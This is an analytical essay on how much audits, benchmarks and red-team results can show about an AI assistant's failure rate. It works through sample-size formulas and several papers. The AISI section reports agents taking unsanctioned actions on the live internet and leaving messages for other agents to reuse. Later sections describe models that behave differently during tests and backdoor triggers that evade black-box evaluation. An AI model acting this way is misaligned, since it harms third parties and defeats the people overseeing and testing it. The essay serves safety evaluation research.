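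At a threshold of 10%, even the comparison of a million types costs less than either robustness check. Dividing the threshold by ten multiplies the number of audits by about ten. Once √k/ε² is the larger term in the closeness formula, it also multiplies the number of unaudited inputs by about a hundred. So below a threshold of about 0.014%, the comparison of ten categories costs more than the density ratio bound.

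**Number of types.** For the 1% claim, a closeness test needs fewer samples than the Γ = 5 audit for up to about 50,000 types, and fewer than the ten-group audit for up to about 360,000. The sample sizes for the two robustness checks don't depend on the number of types.

The density ratio bound needs about 300 audits for each unit of Γ. At Γ = 2 it needs 598 audits, as many as the closeness test, and no unaudited inputs. At Γ = 10 it costs about as much as the ten-group method, and above about Γ = 15 it costs more than even the comparison of a million types. If no group can exceed 30% of traffic, the ten-group method needs only 900 audits and costs $18,000, less than the density ratio bound at Γ = 5.

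Closeness testing replaces audits with unaudited inputs, so it compares better with the other methods when audits are expensive. Comparing ten categories is cheaper than the Γ = 5 audit if each audit costs more than about 28 cents. At the TikTok price of 8.3 cents, comparing ten categories costs about $300, while the Γ = 5 audit costs $125 and the ten-group audit costs $250. Comparing a million types becomes cheaper than the ten-group audit at about $33 per audit, and cheaper than the Γ = 5 audit at about $89, just above the price of an expert review in *GDPval*. The random audit is the cheapest at every price.

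An automated grader can lower the price of an audit, but only if it is very accurate. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for combining a cheap grader with an expensive one to estimate an average. For yes-or-no grades, the cheap grader is useful only if

disagreement rate < variance of the expensive grades × c_h/(c_h + c_g),

where c_h is the price of an expensive grade and c_g that of a cheap one. At $20 and $0.001, the last factor is almost exactly 1. If the assistant fails 0.5% of the time, the variance is also about 0.5%, so the grader must disagree with the pharmacist on fewer than one output in 200. A less accurate grader wouldn't help even if it were free.

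## What benchmark and red-team results can support

The figures in the last section assume that the auditor can draw inputs from a distribution she chose or measured, but most published safety results come from benchmarks and red teams. A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that someone wrote or selected. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that tries to make the system fail. Developers often have both kinds of result long before they audit real use.

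### A failure rate for the test

In the running example, questions about drug interactions make up 2% of requests. The assistant fails 12% of these questions and 0.49% of all requests. Suppose a benchmark writer who wants hard prompts includes only interaction questions. With 1,000 prompts, the measured failure rate will usually be within two percentage points of 12%. With 100,000, it will usually be within 0.2 points of 12%, which is still far from the overall rate of 0.49%.

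Templates can also make a benchmark underestimate failures. If every prompt has the form "Can I take X with Y?" and the developer trained the assistant on that wording, the benchmark may show no failures while users who describe their pills in their own words get bad advice.

*ASSERT* requires a "bridging argument" for claims about deployment. For the interaction benchmark, that argument would need evidence that interaction questions make up 2% of traffic, evidence that the assistant fails the questions written for the benchmark as often as it fails users' own, and a separate bound for the other 98% of requests.

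If a benchmark is harder than anything in real use, its failure rate is an upper bound on R_Q, and 299 hard prompts with no failures would support the 1% claim. A developer making this argument would also need evidence that the benchmark is that hard. OpenAI's hard prompts often failed to predict even the direction of a change.

The case study in *ASSERT* shows how much a test result can depend on which models play the user and the judge. Microsoft's researchers had a model play users in situations that might lead GPT-5.5 to deceive them. They combined six kinds of deception with four kinds of situation, such as a user who states something false, and generated five scenarios for each combination. A judge model found no violation in 82% of the 120 conversations. Repeating the conversations gave rates between 82% and 87%, and using another model as the user raised the rate above 90%. When different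 judges read the same transcripts, the rate ranged from 80% to 95%. GPT-5.5 ranked first of three systems when it was also the judge, but last when Grok 4.3 was the judge.

With 120 conversations, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way. A hundred times as many conversations would reduce it to 0.6 points but leave the 15-point gap between judges unchanged. Reweighting the four kinds of situation wouldn't help either, because their rates ranged from 77% to 87%, and no mixture of them could produce the figure above 90% that came from changing the simulated user.

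The measured failure rate also depends on the scoring rule. In this study, a conversation fails if it violates any of up to ten criteria. If all ten apply and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a conversation on each, it will flag almost 10% of faultless conversations.

Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more important than enlarging the benchmarks.

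### How much a clean result changes the odds

In the rest of the argument, Kaur sets deployment aside and considers what a clean benchmark result shows about the failure rate on prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses.

Suppose the assistant fails on either 1% or 0.5% of such prompts, and it passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench. The chance of passing all 520 is 0.54% at the higher failure rate and 7.4% at the lower one, so this result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. An auditor who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now favor the lower one by about 14 to 1.

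If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probabilities of a clean result are 59% and 77%. A clean result on the same 520 prompts then moves the odds only from even to 1.3 to 1 in favor of the lower rate, which is almost no evidence.

In general, let p be the higher rate and rp the lower one. Kaur usually takes r = 0.5, because safety reports often claim to have halved a failure rate. The likelihood ratio for n clean prompts is

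Λ = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^n.

To reduce the odds of the higher rate to a fraction τ of what they were, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p)/(1 − rp)), or roughly −ln τ/(p(1 − r)).

If the lower rate is zero, this becomes the zero-failure formula with τ in place of 5%. For r = 0.5, Kaur gives these sample sizes:

| Change in the odds | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
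| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The auditor can choose the row by comparing how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both hypotheses seemed equally likely at first, she should require the odds to change by a factor of 100.

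The formula also gives the lowest rate p at which a benchmark of a given size can provide enough evidence. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the feasible maximum. A benchmark of that size cannot meet even the weakest standard in the table, a factor of two, when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For a factor of 100, the minimum is about 9 in 100,000.

Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem, but the limit depends on the budget and falls if the auditor can run more independent trials. The auditor can also change what counts as a failure. If she counts partial instructions for making a poison as well as complete ones, p rises and the benchmark may become informative again, though the claim then covers this broader kind of failure.

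### One failure compared with a clean sheet

Kaur shows that whether a single harmful output is more informative than hundreds of harmless ones depends on the failure rates an auditor is trying to distinguish. The table shows how much each result on 520 prompts changes the odds between a rate p and half that rate.

| p | No failures | One failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 14 times toward the lower rate | 6.8 times toward the lower rate |
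| 0.5% | 3.7 times toward the lower rate | 1.8 times toward the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times toward the lower rate | 1.5 times toward the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times toward the lower rate | 1.9 times toward the higher rate |

One failure and no failures are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), which is 0.13% here. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than none, and the reverse is true above it.

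Kaur presents the second half of this result as a point in favor of benchmarks, but it is surprising only in a narrow range of p. When p is above about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, because a system with the higher rate would usually have failed more often. So p must be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to count against the system and to do so less strongly than no failures would count in its favor.

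One confirmed, reproducible failure also nearly settles a different question, whether the system can produce the harmful output at all. A clean benchmark result provides little evidence on that question. Kaur warns against comparing evidence about whether a failure can occur with evidence about a rate.

### Eight benchmarks

Kaur then checks whether eight safety test suites are large enough. Kaur assumes the same failure rates for all eight, so the result for each suite depends only on its size.

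To rule out a 1% failure rate, a zero-failure audit needs 299 prompts, and all of the eight suites have that many except XSTest, which has 250. To rule out a 0.1% rate, it needs 2,995, but the largest suite, SafetyBench, has only 2,100. A system that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time and all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model. AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting that drop, and SafetyBench has a 59% chance.

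Kaur acknowledges that size isn't the only problem. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either supports no bound on how often an assistant writes harmful replies.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

A skilled red team can get more evidence from a few attempts than a benchmark gets from thousands of prompts. Suppose a campaign of attacks breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against an acceptable system (90%) as against an unsafe one (10%). A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure for equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

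But suppose the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable system as for an unsafe one, and five failed campaigns in a row provide less evidence than one did before. Red teams usually report the attack success rate, which is 90% for unsafe systems in both cases. Kaur argues that the evidence depends on the difference between the two rates, which Kaur calls *discrimination*.

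To measure the first rate, a red team has to run its campaign against a model it knows to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires models known to be acceptable.

Both measurements also take many campaigns. Suppose the red team breaks an unsafe reference model in 9 of 10 campaigns and an acceptable one in 1 of 10. The lower 95% confidence bound on the rate for the unsafe model is 61%, and the upper bound for the acceptable model is 39%. At these bounds, the red team is only about 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. If the measured rates were exact, it would be 9 times as likely.

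When a red team fails to break a system, the result supports the narrow claim that the system resists attackers who resemble that team. It doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary users, even if the red team is good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones.

### Testing the assumption of independence

All these calculations count independent trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in response to the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur requires a second trial to start again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

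Benchmark prompts can depend on each other too, because their writers often produce several versions of one idea. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. The usual correction reduces the 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones. Kaur recommends modeling the families directly with a *beta-binomial* distribution, in which each family has its own failure rate. With that model, the upper confidence bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.57% to about 1.2%, so the run no longer supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

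Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that on 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five per prompt, or 1,640 in total. If each of the four prompts had at least one bad response, between 4 and 20 responses were bad, so the published counts only narrow the observed rate per response to between 0.24% and 1.2%.

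An auditor can test for dependence by recording which prompts belong together and checking whether failures cluster within those groups. This works only if the run contains failures.

### Asking the same question many times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer the next time. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 2% of the time, testers who try the prompt three times have a 94% chance of seeing no harmful answer, and testers who try it a hundred times still have a 13% chance.

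In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four older models on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. With three responses per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt, every model had fewer prompts with no failures than with three.

That decrease is partly automatic, because a prompt tried more times has more chances to fail. Testing each prompt once can still estimate the *average* failure rate correctly. If half of all prompts have a 2% failure rate and the other half never fail, a single response to each of many random prompts will give about 1%, the true average.

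Repeating the same prompts is an inefficient way to estimate an average. Broadwater collected 9,000 responses from each of two models, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.3, each model's 9,000 responses would be equivalent to only about 290 independent ones. Broadwater says that intervals that assume independence may be too narrow. Repetition is useful when the claim is about repeated tries. For example, a user who sends a prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 33% chance of at least one failure in twenty tries.

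Broadwater predicts the number of incidents by multiplying the measured rates by an expected number of queries. For Gemma 3N, the prediction is 5,361 incidents per 100,000 queries if only harmful answers count, and 19,504 if failures to refuse count as well. These figures assume that every query is one of the benchmark's risky prompts, in equal proportions. A service that receives mostly harmless requests, such as for recipes, would have far fewer incidents, but the study doesn't estimate how many.

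### Audits that follow the auditor's suspicions

Red teams rarely work through a fixed list of tests. They use the last result to guess where the system is weak, test there next, and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary confidence bounds don't account for tests chosen and stopped this way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) works out what such an audit can show.

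They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the population and on which the system's success rate is below a target q. They then test two opposed hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis:** no failure mode exists.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** from some point within the first m checks onward, every group the auditor chooses is a failure mode.

An audit can reject the hypothesis that the system is robust or the hypothesis that it would fail this auditor's test. Rejecting the second shows only that the system has passed this test. Both hypotheses can be false, because the system may have a failure mode that this auditor won't find.

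The tests work like a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 and bets on each result before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were exactly q. If the hypothesis being tested is true, she can't expect to make money, whichever groups she picks and whenever she stops. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, so if she gets there, she can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

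Suppose q is 90% and she bets against the model as if the true success rate were 70%. Each failure multiplies her money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each success by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Three failures in a row turn $1 into $27, and four failures in nine checks turn it into $23. She can reject the hypothesis about the model after either result.

The auditor tries to reject her hypothesis by betting on successes after the first m checks. At fair odds, each success multiplies her money by at most 1/q, so she needs at least 29 successes if q is 90% and 299 if q is 99%, the same numbers as in a zero-failure audit. Zhou and colleagues report reaching conclusions with as few as 20 observations, but a system can pass that quickly only if q is below about 86%.

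A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor is strong enough. Zhou and colleagues require her strategy to be *asymptotically consistent*, which means that if a failure mode exists, the groups she picks must eventually have success rates below q. They prove that, for such an auditor, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows, so passing the audit means no failure mode exists.

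One strategy that meets this condition is to sample inputs at random and fit a model of where the system fails. More efficient strategies come from research on bandit problems, in which a player tries many slot machines to find the best one. The auditor instead looks for the group on which the system does worst. An expert who follows only hunches may never test that group. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining expert knowledge with a systematic search, and warn against claiming global robustness after a weak audit.

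The theorem describes a limit and doesn't specify how large m has to be. With free text and a rare failure mode, a consistent strategy could still require far more checks than the auditor can run.

The model's hypothesis is also stricter than it looks, because a failure mode can be any group of inputs. Suppose ε = 5%, q = 99%, and the assistant always gives the wrong dose for one drug, which comes up in 0.06% of requests. Those requests, combined with enough harmless ones to make up 5% of traffic, form a group with a 1.2% failure rate, which is a failure mode. Ruling out every such group is essentially the same as showing that fewer than 1% of requests fail under any shift with a density ratio bound of Γ = 1/ε = 20. A random audit can support that claim with about 6,000 checks that find no failures, regardless of the auditor's skill.

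### Questions the model may have seen in training

Developers train large models on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. A model can therefore pass a benchmark by remembering the answers. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies what an evaluator can still learn from a model's outputs on test questions it may have seen.

For most kinds of input, benchmark and red-team results support almost no conclusions about how often a model will fail. Two models could both answer every test question correctly, even if one is always right on all other inputs and the other is always wrong. Their failure rates in deployment would then differ by the total probability of the inputs that aren't in the test. Because the evaluator sees identical outputs, both models get the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least half that difference for one of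 them.

Evaluation from outputs alone therefore works only if a small number of inputs carries almost all the probability. Talwar calls such distributions *amenable* and shows that an evaluator can handle them as follows:

1. She records the model's outputs on a first sample of inputs.
2. She draws a second sample, uses the recorded output for every input that also appeared in the first, and counts every other input as a failure.
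3. She reports the average.

If the same questions keep coming up, few inputs in the second sample are new and the estimate is accurate. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot that many people ask for the price of a monthly pass. The model may well have memorized the answer, but that is no reason to leave the question out, because users will get the same answer. With long free-text conversations, almost every input is new, so the estimated failure rate is near 100%.

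If k inputs account for nearly all the probability, measuring the failure rate to within α takes on the order of k/α² samples in the worst case, compared with 1/α² for questions that the model can't have seen. The auditor also has to add the probability of the remaining inputs to her bound on the failure rate. In a collection of Reddit posts that Talwar cites, 10,000 words account for nearly 93% of all word occurrences, and 100,000 words for nearly 99%. Testing a text-to-speech system on those 100,000 words would cover most of its use but couldn't support a claim that it fails on fewer than 1% of word occurrences, because slightly more than 1% would remain untested.

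Talwar also mentions a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 tasks. This is weaker evidence because each task covers many different inputs. A model that has memorized one request to translate a letter may still fail on a different letter.

New inputs can get around memorization even if the evaluator doesn't know their correct answers, but only when those answers follow a known type of rule. Suppose the task is to say whether an even or odd number of certain switches are on, and the evaluator doesn't know which switches count. To check a test question, she asks the model about a random setting of the switches, flips every switch that is on in the test question, and asks again. If the model computes a rule of this type, its two answers will match if the rule gives "even" for the test question and differ if it gives "odd". She can then compare that result with the test question's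 known answer without relying on anything the model memorized.

Nobody has found a comparable pattern for a chat assistant's replies. But an auditor with a trusted grader doesn't need one, because she can collect new conversations and have the grader check the replies directly. The usual sample sizes then apply, and old benchmarks remain useful mainly for comparing models. Talwar notes that image classifiers scored lower on newly collected pictures than on the old benchmark but mostly kept their ranking.

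### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The problems of dependence and of matching a test to real use both arise in a recent cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reports running the evaluation 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

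Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, and the exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. This interval would be correct if the runs were independent and all had the same chance of such an action, but neither was true.

According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, seven models took part, so the 8.2% is an average over very different systems. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions account for one or two of the ten runs, leaving eight or nine for Mythos 5. If AISI had divided the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have taken unsanctioned action in about half of its runs. For each of the five models that took no such action, the upper confidence bound on the rate of unsanctioned action would still be about 16%, so their clean results would be weak evidence of good behavior.

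The runs also affected one another. Business Standard reports that an agent left messages inviting others to collaborate, and that agents in later runs reused material it had left behind. The effective number of trials may therefore be well below 122. The 122 attempts also covered only two challenges, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog. As with repeated prompts, more attempts would improve the estimate for those two challenges but provide little evidence about others.

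AISI ran the tests from July 25 to 28, 2026, with live internet access and with the classifiers that normally block cyber misuse switched off. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that AISI stressed that developers don't normally offer the models to the public in this form.

The 10 runs show that such behavior can happen, since one confirmed case is enough to establish that. They don't give a failure rate for the products customers use, even if the tasks are reweighted, because the classifiers were switched off, which changes the system being tested. Estimating that rate would require a sample of runs from real use with the classifiers on.

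## When no small sample is enough

An audit that finds no failures can still mislead in ways that a larger sample wouldn't fix, or would fix only if it were impractically large. The failures may be so rare that no realistic audit would contain one. They may occur on inputs that users often send but the audit almost never draws. Or the assistant may behave better during tests than in use, in which case the covariate shift assumption fails because the same request gets a different answer.

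### Failures too rare for the budget

Suppose an assistant has a billion conversations a month, and the developer wants a 95% chance that none of them helps somebody build a chemical weapon. The failure rate then has to be below about 5 in 100 billion. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58 billion checks with no failures, which is 58 times the month's traffic. The ratio is the same for any amount of traffic, so random checks before release can show that a failure probably won't happen only if the audit is far larger than the use it covers.

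Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample without failures looks the same whether the true probability of failure is 10^−10 or 10^−20. The difference matters because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more common, especially if someone chooses the inputs to cause it.

### Failures that hide among untested inputs

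A triage tool takes 20 yes-or-no answers about a patient, so it has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. A hospital wants to know, to within 50, how many of them the tool gets wrong. Each set of answers can be written as a 20-digit binary number. One such tool might never fail, while another might fail on a block of 101 consecutive numbers whose location the auditor doesn't know.

She runs 2,595 checks. As long as every result is correct, the results don't help her choose the next input, so she may as well pick all the inputs in advance. The chance that any of them falls in the block is at most about 2,595 × 101/2^20, or 25%. So at least three times out of four, she sees only correct answers, whichever tool she is checking. Any number of failures she then reports is off by more than 50 for one of the tools: the one with the block if she reports 50 or fewer, and the perfect one if she reports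 more. If the two tools are equally likely, her report is off by more than 50 at least three-eighths of the time.

Wu and colleagues, whose method for auditing several environments at once appeared earlier, turn this argument into a theorem. For inputs of n binary digits, suppose the number of checks T and the allowed error M satisfy

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

Then no evaluator who sees only outputs can count the failures to within M, with probability at least 2/3, for every program up to a given size, even if that size limit is only a fixed multiple of n. Small programs are enough to hide the failures, because deciding whether a number lies in a block takes only two comparisons. The number of checks can even exceed the length of the program's own description. (The theorem holds for all sufficiently large n, so the 20-digit case illustrates the counting and isn't an application of it.)

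The theorem is consistent with the earlier bounds. If the auditor draws her 2,595 inputs at random and finds no failures, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.12% of all possible inputs fail, which is true of both tools. But patients aren't spread evenly across all possible inputs. If 2% of them fall in the block, the faulty tool fails 2% of the time, and inputs in the block are on average about 200 times as common in use as in the audit. Assuming a density ratio bound of Γ = 5 would have excluded this case.

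If an input consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, a program could try every possible input for about $1,050, at a tenth of a cent per check. With 40 answers, that would cost about $1.1 billion, and a few sentences of free text contain much more than 40 binary digits.

For some classes of program, a small random sample will probably catch any wrong program. For example, any two different parity functions, the even-or-odd switch rules from the last section, disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the auditor knows that the tool computes some parity function, ten random checks will expose a wrong one with probability 99.9%. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, but they haven't proved it.

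### Models that behave differently during tests

In *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, Hilton imagines a model that infers the current year from its input. It behaves exactly as its developers want until it infers that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. To test for this, an auditor could change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model would probably detect that the other details don't fit. Recent models can often tell tests from real use, as Williams and colleagues found with GPT-5.2, although this doesn't mean that they behave worse outside tests.

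*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how wrong an evaluation of such a model can be. The inputs that set off the bad behavior are called *triggers*. An input is a trigger with probability at most ε in the evaluation and at least δ in deployment. Loss is measured from 0 to 1, and its average is higher by L on triggers than on other inputs. On every other input, the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model. The evaluator sees only outputs and has no access to deployment.

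If the evaluator draws m random test inputs, the chance that none is a trigger is at least (1 − ε)^m. In that case the safe and unsafe models look the same, though their losses in deployment differ by at least δL. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose ε = 1 in 10,000, δ = 10%, L = 1 and the evaluator runs 300 tests. The expected error is then at least 2.4 percentage points, which is too large to support a 1% claim. This bound is conservative. When the two models' test results look the same, any single estimate must miss their losses by at least δL/2 on average, which doubles the figure. About 30,000 tests would give the evaluator a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger. But if the tests never contain the cue that the model responds to, ε is zero and running more of them doesn't help.

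This argument doesn't require the model to deceive anyone. One of Srivastava's examples is a car that engineers rarely test in snow before it is driven in a snowy region. If the engineers record the weather, this is ordinary covariate shift with a very large density ratio. The covariate shift assumption fails only if the audit record omits the trigger, which could be as minor as how quickly a simulated tool responds.

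Red teamers can choose each test after seeing earlier results, so Srivastava also considers an evaluator who does this. Here a random hash function scatters the triggers, giving every new input the same probability ε of being a trigger. Choosing tests cleverly then doesn't help, and the error is at least (εL/4) × (1 − mε). In the example, this lower bound is 0.0024 percentage points, far too small to undermine a 1% claim. It is small because triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in deployment as in the tests.

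Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers common in deployment but impossible to find. Each input comes with a code, and the model misbehaves only if a secret function turns the code into the rest of the input. Someone in deployment holds a key for reversing the function and uses it to attach a valid code to every input, so δ = 1. An evaluator with any realistic amount of computing time can distinguish the unsafe model from a safe one only negligibly better than by guessing.

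This result assumes that certain cryptographic functions exist, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. It fails if the evaluator can compute the secret function, because she could then pick a code and calculate the matching input. The result therefore applies to a planted backdoor with an accomplice in deployment, not to an assistant that is bad at drug interactions.

### Whether trained systems resemble the worst case

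The proofs place failures wherever an auditor is least likely to find them. It isn't obvious why training would put them there, and Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models contain such triggers.

Some evidence suggests that failures in real systems are easier to find. In DNV's simulated cruise control, failures were concentrated in a small region near the edge of the conditions that a simplified model had labeled safe, so a search focused on that edge can find them much faster than random tests. Wu and Hilton searched for rare outputs of small language models by following gradients, which show how changing a word would make the output more or less likely. This beat random sampling for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Gradients could hardly have helped if the inputs that produce those outputs were scattered like the values of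 a hash function.

The same experiments also give a reason for caution, because the method that scored each word separately did best only on the smaller models. On the larger ones, a search that allowed for interactions between words did better, and even the largest model had only four layers. Wu and Hilton also point out that training a model to resist attacks found by one search method generally gives weak protection against attacks found by another, so some failures that the first search missed evidently remain. Researchers have also deliberately trained backdoors into language models, which shows that trained networks can hold the kind of trigger that Srivastava describes.

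Regularity seems a reasonable assumption for failures that arise by accident in ordinary use. It is a poor assumption if someone is looking for failures, or if the model has learned to distinguish tests from real use. The auditor can't tell from a clean sample which situation she is in.

### Sampling where failures are likely

An auditor who suspects where the failures are can draw more of her sample from there and correct for it with the same kind of weights as in the audit of several environments. This is *importance sampling*. If she draws from a distribution A, the failure rate under P is

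R_P = average over A of (P(x)/A(x)) × f(x),

where f(x) is the chance of failure on input x. The correction is exact as long as A gives some probability to every input that can fail.

Suppose long conversations about several drugs make up 0.1% of traffic, and an assistant fails on 1% of them and on nothing else. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so random sampling would find one failure per 100,000 checks on average. If an auditor instead draws 500 conversations from that group and 500 from all traffic, she should expect about five failures. Each counts as about 0.002 of a failure, because such conversations are about 500 times as common in her sample as in traffic. With five failures, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, from 1,000 checks.

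This is an estimate, though, and an upper confidence bound is harder to get. Only 500 of her checks come from the other 99.9% of traffic. Even with no failures among them, the failure rate there could still be 0.6%. Importance sampling can measure a rare failure precisely once the auditor knows where it is, but it can't rule out failures elsewhere any faster than random sampling does. She needs a separate argument that the rest of the traffic is safe.

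If she drew all 1,000 conversations from the suspicious group, she could measure that group more precisely, but she would see no failures outside it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls a milder version of this problem *under-coverage*. If A gives too little probability to some of the failures, they seldom appear, and each one that does gets an enormous weight, so the estimate can be far too low in most audits and far too high in a few. DNV uses a statistical model to predict where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. Like the auditor, DNV draws part of every sample from normal operation, which protects the estimate when that prediction is wrong.

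Several recent methods apply the idea to a model's answers instead of its inputs. For a single prompt, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each by how likely the original model was to write it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They pause partway through the answers and generate more continuations of those that seem to be heading toward harm. Suppose one answer in 1,000 starts by agreeing to a dangerous request, and one in 1,000 of those goes on to give usable instructions. A few thousand samples at each stage are enough to estimate this one-in-a-million probability, which would otherwise take millions.

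For a prompt the auditor already has, these methods measure how often the model's randomly sampled responses are harmful. They don't measure how often users send that prompt or identify other dangerous prompts.

### Estimating rare failures from inside the model

Importance sampling still needs to find at least one failure. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, is looking for methods that don't need one. Wu and Hilton, who worked on this at the center, call the problem *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the probability of a bad output that is too rare to observe by sampling, given a model, a formally specified distribution of inputs and a definition of the bad output.

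They use a cryptographic example to explain why this might be possible. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 binary digits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular result, but the probability that a random input does so is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2^256, by treating the output as random. Hilton hopes for something similar with the 2032 model. An estimator might find three neurons that each detect a different clue to the date and that together trigger the bad behavior when all three fire. If each fires on one input in 1,000, and they fire independently, the estimator can calculate a probability of one in a billion without constructing a convincing newspaper from 2032.

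Wu and Hilton tested a simple version on language models with one, two and four layers. The "failure" was that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was a particular one. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they found the true probabilities with 2^32 runs, about four billion. Their best method using internal activations worked as follows:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record its activations just before the final step.
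2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
3. Combine the first part from every input with the second part from every other. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, or about four billion if n is 65,536.
4. Report the share of these combinations that produce the target token.

The method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. Its third step treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can bias the estimates when the activations aren't normally distributed.

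In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running inputs through it. They start from a description of the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and measures of how far the activations depart from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers, they compared this method with random sampling, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. Their estimates had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, a hundred times rarer than sampling could handle.

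Those networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs. A chat assistant is a trained network, and its input distribution is available only as a collection of examples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list both cases as open problems. Their error guarantee is also an average over random networks, so it wouldn't give an auditor an upper confidence bound for a particular network.

### The choice of input distribution

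Even a perfect estimator would give the failure rate only for the distribution someone specified. At Hilton's talk, an audience member asked why the probability of catastrophe under an ordinary distribution would be informative about a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that any kind of adversarial training depends on thinking of plausible situations, but wasn't sure this was a very good answer.

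He did describe how low-probability estimation could make the task easier. The auditor can't write a convincing article because she doesn't know who will be president in 2032, but she can randomize the name and many other details. Some combination might convince the model, and the estimator only has to detect that such combinations exist. Wu and Hilton therefore suggest a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability.

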